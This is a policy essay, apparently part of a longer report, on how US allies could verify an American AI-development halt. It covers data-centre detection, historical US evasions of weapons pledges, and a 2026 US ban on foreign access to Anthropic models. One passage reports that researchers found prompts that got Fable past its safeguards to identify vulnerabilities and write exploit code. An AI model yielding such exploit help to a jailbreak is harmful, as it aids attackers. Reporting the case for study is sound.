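| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 years | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | 40 years | Much less likely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 400 years | Hardly, from physical signs |

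Large data centres are conspicuous mainly because of their cooling equipment. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents produces far more heat than other buildings of its size, and analysts can recognise the equipment that removes it. Smaller facilities use the same kind of cooling as ordinary commercial buildings. Large data centres also stand out by their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough that investigators could work through them all. Millions of commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest facility in the table.

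The 10,000 threshold depends heavily on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres from satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may well do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Their estimates for deliberately hidden facilities are even less certain. They say only that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, and that one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

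Allies could therefore be fairly confident of finding a new, purpose-built site large enough to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within months. They could be less confident of detecting a run that broke the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass that ceiling in a month. The draft requires clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be declared, but satellite searches start to become unreliable once a cluster is smaller than several hundred times that size. An ally relying on its own observations would have reason to prefer a higher ceiling, at least as the threshold for making an accusation.

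Human sources could fill some of the gaps. A project with 100,000 chips would need engineers, electricians, suppliers and managers, and someone would have to account for the spending. NDTV reports that a system of 200,000 chips cost more than $7 billion and needs 300 MW, as much electricity as 250,000 homes use. A project half that size would still cost more than $3.5 billion and need 150 MW, somewhat more than the power figure in the table. People notice spending and construction on that scale. Smaller projects involve fewer people and leave fewer traces in sales records and building permits, so human sources would reveal less about the same projects that are hard to detect physically.

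### The chips that everyone knows about

All these methods are for finding data centres, and an American government that wanted to cheat might not need a hidden one. It could use part of a known site. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the largest had 300,000, according to Epoch, and the record has been doubling every seven months. If that trend has continued, the largest site at the end of 2026 holds well over 1.5 million, and the secret project in the worked example would take up about 6 percent of it. Satellite images of the site would look the same before and during the project.

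During a halt, companies could keep running existing models for their customers, so these data centers would still draw power and give off heat day and night. Even with excellent images or the electricity bill, an analyst would find it very hard to tell whether a particular hall was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

Companies might also have chips to spare. Epoch's researchers estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because the newest Nvidia chips are especially good at running models with a lot of text in memory. These figures are calculated, and in a test on one model the actual output was about half the researchers' prediction. But if hardware keeps improving this way while the models stay the same, a company could serve the same number of customers with fewer chips.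 Demand could grow just as quickly, so it is hard to say how many chips would be left over. Allies ought to ask about the purpose of any idle capacity they see building up in American data centres during a halt.

This makes the American case different from the Chinese one, which most work on verification focuses on. Chips are scarcer in China, and outsiders know much less about where they are. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds and omits China from its chart of planned expansion for lack of information. Someone checking on China would worry first about chips and buildings that outsiders don't know about. In the United States, companies announce their largest projects to investors and apply for public permits, but outsiders don't know what work is going on inside.

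The size of the American fleet also makes it hard to find missing chips by subtraction. In principle, an ally could add up all the chips delivered to the United States, subtract those Washington had declared, and ask about the difference. But to notice a gap of 140,000 in a fleet of 14 million, it would need both figures to be accurate to within one percent, and public estimates are far less accurate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. An error of about 7 percent in that one figure would be as large as the whole secret project.

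Cheating in a known building would probably be harder than this suggests. The company that owned the building would have to cooperate, or at least not ask what a customer was doing. Technicians would see the machines every day, and other customers might want the capacity. A government could classify the work and bind the staff to secrecy, as it does in other fields, but the secret would still depend on a private company with foreign customers, foreign employees and a lot to lose. A smaller facility run by the government would involve fewer outsiders.

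Koopmanschap and Barten think that if inspectors were allowed in, their presence, cameras and continuous checks on what declared chips are doing would be technically sufficient to prevent violations in a monitored building, because inspectors who were still in doubt could have the power switched off. That may be optimistic, since Scher and Thiergart expect some of these checks to be difficult against a capable state, and a complete shutdown would also stop lawful work. But inspections would clearly make declared facilities much worse places to cheat, so a government that wanted to continue would prefer chips it had never declared.

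The first inventory would therefore matter a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored building, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. The United States would have to account for 14 million chips or more at that point, and the MIRI draft allows 120 days. Even an honest government would probably make errors of roughly one percent in that time. Allies couldn't tell from the totals whether an error of that size was honest or deliberate, so they would need to compare the American list with the factories' records chip by chip.

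### Could allies that rely on American intelligence watch America?

Allies could watch the largest sites themselves. France, Germany, Italy and Japan have their own imaging satellites, and European companies sell images commercially. Epoch's researchers built their catalogue from public sources, so the analysis does not require a large intelligence agency. Even a small ally could keep a list of the main American data centres and notice when a new one appeared or an old one doubled in size.

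To learn what happened inside, allies would need intercepted communications or people with access, and seeking either would be awkward for most of them. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand collect signals intelligence in a close partnership with the United States. The partners designed their systems together to monitor other countries, and they share much of the equipment and data. An ally that used these systems against American laboratories would have to hide the operation from the partner it works with every day. If the operation failed, the ally could lose American help against Russia, China or North Korea. Most governments would consider that a large loss to risk for evidence about one research project, particularly if they thought the project probably did not exist. France depends less on American intelligence and might be more willing to try.

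Dependence on the United States would also affect what allies hear about other countries. O'Keefe's plan for an allied agreement relies on influential states to use their intelligence to find lapses. The United States would supply much of that intelligence, but naturally less about itself. An ally might get a detailed American briefing on a suspicious building in China and nothing comparable on one in Texas. An ally that doubted Washington was keeping its own promise would also have to question the briefing, since a government that was secretly continuing development would have a motive to exaggerate Chinese cheating as an excuse.

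China could supply some of what was missing. It has a large intelligence service, no American partnership to protect and strong reason to look for violations. In a halt that included China, its claims might be the first warning allies received. They would have to treat it with care, because China would also gain from a quarrel between the United States and its allies. An ally could use satellite images to check a claim that the Americans had built something new, but would probably have to ask the Americans about a claim that they were training a forbidden model in an existing data centre.

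## What does America's record on earlier promises show?

Allies that had to rely on Washington's account of what was happening inside an American data centre would want to know how far they could trust it. The closest precedents are earlier American promises to give up a weapon or to stop testing one. In three known cases, American agencies secretly did things that such a promise arguably forbade. All three cases were small, and the people responsible had usually persuaded themselves that the rule did not cover their work.

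### Nuclear experiments during a test moratorium

The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined it after two more tests in November. During the moratorium the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the first atomic bombs, secretly carried out 35 small experiments with explosives and nuclear material. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report for the laboratory, describes them.

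The laboratory worried that if a bomber crashed and the ordinary explosive in one of its bombs went off, it could set off a nuclear explosion. In older designs a mechanism kept the explosive apart from the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Newer designs kept the two together, so safety depended on the design itself. In June 1959 two members of the design group warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might be unsafe. The laboratory could not settle the question with the computers of the time, and the moratorium ruled out a full test.

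The experimenters therefore built versions of the weapon with much less fissile material. They started with so little that no chain reaction was possible, set off the explosive and took measurements. Then they repeated the experiment with slightly more each time until they detected the start of a chain reaction, from which they could estimate how the complete weapon would behave. The most powerful experiment, in June 1961, released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, roughly one 80-millionth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

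President Eisenhower knew about the work. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, had insisted that his staff be confident that the work was honest and that the president understood it. At the end of December 1959, Eisenhower approved the experiments on the basis that they were "not a nuclear weapon test". That same week he announced that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments" during the moratorium. This was accurate, but few foreign governments would have guessed that it meant setting off bomb parts 50 to 100 feet underground. Officials planned to have a statement ready in case the secret came out.

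The experiments went almost unnoticed until 1976, when Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned them in a memoir. By then the moratorium had been over for fifteen years, and the laboratory's account records no allied protest. Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, agreed that the experiments had not been bomb tests, because they had no nuclear yield. But Thorn and Westervelt's figures show that the yield was tiny, not always zero.

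This case is the best guide to what could happen under a halt that made exceptions for safety work. The laboratory was studying a real safety problem, and its results led the military to modify one type of bomb. When a B-52 crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in a modified bomb detonated without a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely with the old design. But the laboratory also used the method to study how fissile materials behave under pressure, and the work preserved some of the skills it needed when full testing resumed in 1961. Safety evaluations during an AI halt could also keep a frontier research team in practice, even if everyone involved was honest about the evaluations' purpose.

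The exception grew in the late 1970s, when the Carter administration was negotiating a complete test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union. The administration decided that the ban should allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds, 250 times the largest yield at Los Alamos. Most of the officials who argued about the limit did not know that the Los Alamos experiments had taken place. The talks produced no treaty, and in 1995 President Clinton took the stricter position that a test ban should allow no nuclear yield.

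### The toxin in the CIA's storeroom

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision in February 1970 to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. In May 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, roughly two teaspoons, in one of its own little-used storerooms. *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of the Church Committee's Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, includes testimony from the officials involved.

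The Army stored the CIA's toxins at Fort Detrick, its biological laboratory in Maryland. After Nixon's decision, Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, drafted a proposal to move the stock to a private company. His superior turned it down, and Gordon told Fort Detrick that the CIA was giving up everything stored there. Some days later, before listing the stock for destruction, a Fort Detrick project officer called to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon consulted two colleagues and accepted. The containers turned out to hold 11 grams, apparently because they included some of the Army's own supply.

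Gordon testified that he had regarded the toxin as a chemical, not a biological agent, and had read Nixon's announcements as applying to military programmes and to war. This is hard to accept in full, because his draft proposal suggested using a private warehouse, which he had little reason to do if he was sure that the order did not apply. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, reported that the man who kept the toxin did so because it had been so difficult and expensive to isolate that destroying it seemed senseless.

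A White House memorandum of February 1970 clearly covered toxins, whether made by biological processes or by chemical synthesis. It went to Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, but it was classified secret, and Gordon never saw it. Helms told the Church Committee (1975) that the order certainly applied to the CIA and that he and his deputy had agreed to comply. They passed the instruction down orally and accepted a report that their staff had carried it out. When Church asked who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms said he had read about it in the newspapers, among other things. Gordon swore that no order to destroy the toxin had reached him.

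Nixon may not have known that the CIA had such a stock. Helms did not remember telling him, and said the agency would not normally have told the White House group studying the policy about a secret activity of this kind.

An inventory did not help either. A Defense Department official told the Church Committee that the Pentagon ordered the six Fort Detrick laboratories in January 1970 to list all their biological agents. Later messages added toxins. The list sent to senior officials did not include the shellfish toxin, which was moved to the CIA at about the time the laboratory compiled the list. Senator Walter Mondale said that this came close to fraud. The Pentagon had sent its instructions only to its own offices, so nobody required the CIA to produce its own list. An inventory of AI chips at the start of a halt could fail in the same way if it covered companies and the Department of Energy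 but left the intelligence agencies to check themselves.

The CIA itself exposed the matter. Colby had told his staff to report past activities that might be questionable, and a tip from an officer led to a search. The agency informed the White House at once and the Senate committee within about a month, and the committee held public hearings that September.

For most of the five years that the CIA kept the poison, its employees were violating a presidential order and a public pledge, but not yet a treaty. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, testified that the treaty became binding on the United States only in March 1975, about eight weeks before the discovery. Members also had until the end of that year to destroy their stocks. Senator Frank Church, the chairman, therefore overstated the legal breach when he said the CIA had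 kept the poison for five years after the United States made a solemn international commitment.

Leonard did not expect the discovery to stop other governments from signing agreements with Washington, because they would see that its leaders had not planned the evasion. But he expected them to be more demanding when American negotiators said that a treaty needed no complicated enforcement. Before the discovery, he said, a simple American assurance had generally been enough.

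### Secret research on germ weapons

The same treaty was at issue in September 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects. In the first, called Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb after failing to buy a real one. In the second, the Pentagon assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist could do it. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs. In the third, which had not yet begun, the Pentagon planned to make a new strain of anthrax like one Russian scientists had created and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

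The Convention lets states keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to spread germs for hostile purposes. The CIA's lawyers concluded that a model bomb was lawful because the aim was defensive, and intelligence officials stressed that it had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. A State Department official replied that even part of a bomb was forbidden, whatever the reason for building it. A review led by a White House lawyer allowed the work to go ahead, but officials debated the question again after the tests and could not agree.

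Outside experts were also divided. Leonard, by then a former diplomat, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, formerly the chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation" (Brugger, 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). The people who knew the treaty best disagreed, so it is hard to call the projects a clear violation. But an ally could not have joined the argument, because it did not know the projects existed.

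Former officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects and that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada factory to the White House. The CIA said it had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees about its own work. If both accounts are right, an ally that asked Clinton himself about the projects could have received a sincere but false denial.

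The disclosure came weeks after the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol to enforce the treaty. The protocol would have required states to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to inspection, probably including the contractor's laboratory in Ohio that was to make the anthrax. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the administration rejected it in significant part to keep such projects secret. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, denied any connection. *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001) reports her saying that the protocol's main fault was that it "would make it very hard to do biodefense". The two explanations overlap a good deal, because one of the officials' main objections to inspections was that they would show an enemy where American defences were weak.

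The news did not publicly widen the rift between President Bush and other Western governments, although The Times of London had expected it to. Brugger found that European states, which had strongly supported the protocol, stayed silent. One European official told him that Washington would have been the first to "point the finger" at another country doing the same work, and that other states could now more easily pass off suspicious research as defence. The official expected Western governments to raise the matter privately. A week after the story appeared, the attacks of 11 September gave them a strong reason not to press the issue. The sharpest official comment came from Russia, where Alexander Gorbovsky of the state munitions agency said that developing a new anthrax strain would violate the ban.

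### A broken promise to Britain, and spying on Germany

Aschenbrenner's model for bringing allies into an AGI project is the wartime atomic partnership with Britain, which is not an encouraging precedent. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it.

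Roosevelt had not told Congress about either agreement. After his death in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy of the second. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the act, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such law if Congress had seen the agreement.

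In response, a small group of British ministers decided in January 1947, without consulting the full cabinet, to build a British bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952. The United States restored close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

Congress overrode the promises openly, in a public law, without ever having seen them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a president would lie about a halt, but it is relevant to how long the promise would last. One president's private commitment lasted less than eighteen months after his death. Allies that lost access to American AI models in 2026 have a more recent reason to ask who else in Washington a president's promise would bind. Britain could still rely on scientists who had worked on the wartime project, whereas an ally that had closed its frontier laboratories under a halt might have to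 start again with much less.

In the spying case, the German government said in October 2013 that it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The news followed months of disclosures from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had given to journalists. The White House replied that the United States was not monitoring Merkel's communications and would not do so, but it did not deny having done so before. Press reports traced the surveillance to 2002, before she became chancellor. Officials told American reporters that President Obama had learned of it only that summer, and the NSA denied a German newspaper's claim that its director had told Obama in 2010.

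Merkel complained to Obama directly, and Germany sought a mutual agreement not to spy but did not get one. In 2014, after further allegations of American spying, Germany asked the CIA's senior officer in Berlin to leave, but the two countries' intelligence services kept working together. The surveillance did not break a treaty, because the United States had signed no agreement with Germany ruling it out. But an ally preparing to inspect American data centres should assume that American agencies would be interested in what its inspectors reported to their government.

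### Promises the United States kept

The 11 grams of toxin were a small remnant of an arsenal that the United States did give up. Nixon acted before there was a treaty and without waiting for the Soviet Union. Senator Charles Mathias told the Church Committee that the Defense Department destroyed its agents and then repeated the process three or four times, more than many scientists thought necessary. Much of the destruction was done in public to convince other countries, and Church recalled elaborate television coverage. In January 1973 a committee reported to Nixon that the disposal was virtually complete. Leonard knew of no other country that had admitted to having stocks.

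The United States also destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, more than 27,000 tonnes. It finished in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors monitored the work, so other countries did not have to rely on American assurances that the weapons were destroyed, although American law still limits some inspections under the treaty. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed what it declared, but this does not prove that it declared everything. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the next year Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury.

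The moratorium on explosive nuclear tests is a longer-running and less formal promise. The last American test was in September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn, and presidents of both parties have continued it even though the Senate refused to ratify the test ban treaty in 1999. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon without nuclear explosions. No announced explosive test took place in the months after the order. The 33-year-old policy survived, but allies saw how easily a president could put it in doubt.

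Foreign governments can check most of this record. Seismic stations around the world would very probably detect a nuclear explosion of military size. They could not reliably detect experiments as small as those at Los Alamos in 1960, so other states still depend largely on what Washington tells them about the smallest tests. During a halt, allies would depend on Washington in a similar way for information about small AI projects.

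The United States gave up fairly little by keeping these three promises. Leonard testified that Nixon gave up biological weapons on the advice of his own defence secretary, because the country would be safer without them whether or not others followed. The chemical weapons were old and dangerous to store. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, more than any other country, so an end to testing helped preserve its advantage in knowledge. These cases show that American institutions can dismantle a large programme and keep it closed for decades when they do not much want it back. They provide little evidence of how those institutions would behave if many officials believed that the forbidden technology would decide the next war.

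### Who knew, and how the secrets came out

| Case | How officials justified it | Did the president know? | Years before it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos experiments | Too small to be weapon tests | Yes, he approved them | 16 | An adviser's memoir |
| CIA toxin | A chemical, outside a military ban | Probably not | 5 | CIA search and Senate hearings |
| Germ-weapon research | Defensive, so permitted | Not briefed, former officials said | About 4 for Clear Vision | Officials spoke to reporters |
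| Surveillance of Merkel | No agreement forbade it | Disputed | About 11 | A contractor's leak and press reports |

The first three cases all depended on how a term was defined. Helms thought Gordon had acted from "perfectly decent motives", and the Los Alamos scientists were trying to prevent a nuclear accident. People like these could do a lot of forbidden AI research without thinking they were cheating. They might call a training run an evaluation, or treat improvements to an existing model as maintenance. Even a lie detector would not reveal the violation if the person believed the work was allowed.

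The president usually knew too little, and Eisenhower's approval is the main exception. In the toxin and germ-weapon cases, people well below the president made the decisions, so an ally's confidence in him would have been irrelevant. Allies therefore have more reason to doubt a president's control over the agencies than his sincerity.

To address this problem, Leonard suggested in 1975 that the president's order be sent in writing, unclassified, to the people who handle the forbidden material, and that officials certify in return that their offices comply. He had heard that the Army did something similar for the treaty limiting missile defences. This might well have worked with Gordon, who said that he would have been "a darned fool" not to search the laboratory if he had received such an order. It would be less useful against someone willing to sign a false statement.

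American officials, legislators or insiders played a central part in exposing every case in the table, and no allied intelligence service is known to have uncovered any of them. This is an advantage over a closed state, where an officer with doubts has no independent legislature or press to turn to. But an ally could not count on exposure coming in time. The Senate inquiry came just after the Watergate scandal, when Congress was unusually eager to investigate the executive branch. The toxin stayed hidden for five years, and in a halt, that could be long enough for secret work on algorithms to make the agreement pointless.

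### Why the cases do not give a rate of cheating

The share of bad cases here is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the United States would cheat. Historians and journalists remember these episodes because they are striking, while hundreds of promises that officials kept never became stories. Any violation that is still secret is missing as well. If the three weapons cases were the only lapses in a hundred comparable promises, the rate would be 3 percent. If there were only ten such promises and three more violations remained secret, it would be 60 percent. Nobody knows which is closer, and the promises differ so much in how hard they were to keep that an average would mean little anyway.

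The cases are more useful as evidence of what kinds of failure are possible, and the Soviet biological programme shows how much worse a failure can be. The Soviet Union joined the same treaty as the United States. According to Miller and colleagues, it then built entire cities for developing germ weapons, employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, smallpox and plague. The CIA's violation, by contrast, fitted in a room of about 8 by 10 feet. American intelligence suspected the Soviet programme but did not understand its full extent until insiders defected. The treaty had no inspections, and Moscow said its work was defensive, as Washington said of its own secret projects in 2001.

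The United States destroyed its arsenal openly, but this did not convince the Soviet programme's leaders. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's most senior scientists, wrote after he defected that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were still making germ weapons. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the former American sites with a Soviet inspection team and found no weapons programme there.

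## What did allies learn from losing access to American models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from Anthropic's two most capable models. The ban lasted eighteen days, and when Washington began to ease it, selected American organisations got access first. This is the nearest thing allies have to direct experience of how Washington treats them when it thinks a frontier AI system is dangerous, although, unlike the weapons cases, it involved no secret programme and no pledge to give something up.

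### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

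The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

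The department used export controls, which normally apply to things that cross a border, although the models' weights had stayed on American servers. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that American law also recognises a "deemed export", in which a foreigner gains access to controlled technology inside the United States. He notes that it is debatable whether the law covers someone who only uses a model.

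Most public information about Britain's response comes from unnamed officials. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post report that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption for British citizens and companies at the G7 summit in France. An American official called the idea "completely illogical". *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. However, Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Britain probably pressed for access in some form, but it is unclear whether Starmer formally asked for an exemption.

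Other allies raised the matter at the same summit. Three unnamed diplomats told Reuters that leaders had discussed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The leaders spoke mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that the summit produced no agreement.

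On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and exempted named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes them as large companies and agencies, all American. The usual count of more than 100 organisations comes from one unnamed source, quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees, according to the passage of the letter that Reddie quotes. A German engineer at one of the named companies could therefore use Mythos, but the German government could not.

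The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos returned only for the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners.

| Dates in 2026 | American organisations | Allied governments and firms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Fable; Mythos for chosen partners | Fable; Mythos for chosen partners |
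| 12 to 26 June | Neither | Neither |
| 26 to 30 June | Mythos for named organisations | Neither |
| From 1 July | Fable; Mythos for named organisations | Fable; Mythos under negotiation |

The second row may understate what American agencies had. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. The order did not bar Americans, but it is not public whether that work stopped while the models were off.

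A halt would make this kind of dependence more serious, because an ally without its own frontier model would have promised not to build a replacement for the American models it relied on. Washington could then gain an advantage over that ally without any forbidden training, by restricting access to existing models.

The legal method also matters for inspections. If showing a controlled model to a foreigner counts as an export, an allied inspector could need an American licence to examine one in California. A letter like the one of 12 June could then end an inspection the same day, unless both the agreement and American law prevented this.

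### Why did Washington do it?

The official reason was security. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials also feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm that a warning from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it.

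Anthropic disputed the danger. It found that every model it tried, including the less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a leading software vulnerability specialist, also thought the techniques in Amazon's paper mainly helped defenders, according to Hindustan Times. A ban on foreigners was also an odd remedy, since an American criminal could exploit the flaw just as easily. The way the ban ended fits the security explanation better, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

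Another explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic, a company it disliked. Earlier in the year it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The day after the June order, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted of having already thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Relations improved after Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit, and the administration began easing the order within days.

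But the government also intervened with OpenAI, which said on 26 June that it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of vetted partners. The government may have ordered Anthropic to act, rather than asking as it did with OpenAI, partly because of its bad relationship with Anthropic. Events just before the order may also have played a part. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that he refused. An official quoted by IAPP called the export controls "a last resort".

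Allies would worry most if the real aim was to keep America's lead. The official who rejected a British exemption told the New York Post that the policy was about "America making sure the technology is protected". Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Yet a government determined to keep the technology to itself would be unlikely to have restored worldwide access to Fable in under three weeks. Trump had also allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of protecting America's lead.

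The ban itself seems to have been a hasty response to a security scare, made harsher by distrust of the company. The wish to protect an American advantage better explains why American organisations got Mythos back first. Whatever its motives, the United States seems to have given little weight to allies' needs.

The procedure gave allies few chances to be heard. Kessler described the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to formally approve an is-informed letter, and this one had no interagency review. Allies usually deal with Washington through diplomats and defence officials, who would have had no formal opportunity to object on their behalf.

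The wider rules are not much clearer. The administration has declined to publish its security framework for AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), so allies cannot use it to predict the next order. Hindustan Times reported in June that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, to stop issuing public reports.

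### How allied governments reacted

The strongest official reaction came from France. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners" and announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. President Macron warned the other G7 leaders that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. Bergen and Nussbaum reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the US government saw Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally".

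Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation". In his view, the mistake would be to ignore the lesson and fail to diversify. The former British security minister Tom Tugendhat predicted that every country would now ask what it needed for sovereignty.

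Brussels opened talks with the White House. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the organisations cut off. The same article reports that ENISA was still negotiating for access a few days before the order, and Chatham House describes an offer made in early June. ENISA may therefore have lost an agreement it was about to use rather than a system it was already using.

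These politicians complained that their countries depended on a supplier that another government could shut down. None of them accused Washington of secretly building something more powerful. The remedies they favoured, such as buying from Mistral or developing allied models, would make allies less dependent but would not help them find out what American laboratories were doing. These remedies could even make a halt harder to negotiate, since a country that had just paid for its own frontier model to escape American control would be reluctant to stop work on it.

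Hindustan Times compared the ban with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended American atomic cooperation with Britain. The comparison is apt in that both measures cut off a close partner from something it had counted on. But Congress debated the atomic law in public, and the law kept Britain out for twelve years. The 2026 ban was a private letter, so an ally would have had much less warning. It would also have had much less to recover from, because officials withdrew the letter in less than three weeks.

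### What allies can still test

Britain could examine American models more closely than any other ally, through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Under voluntary agreements, the main developers give AISI models to test before release. In April 2026 it found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but lost access under the American order three days after the launch.

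A second setback came in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, but the evidence was mixed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier.

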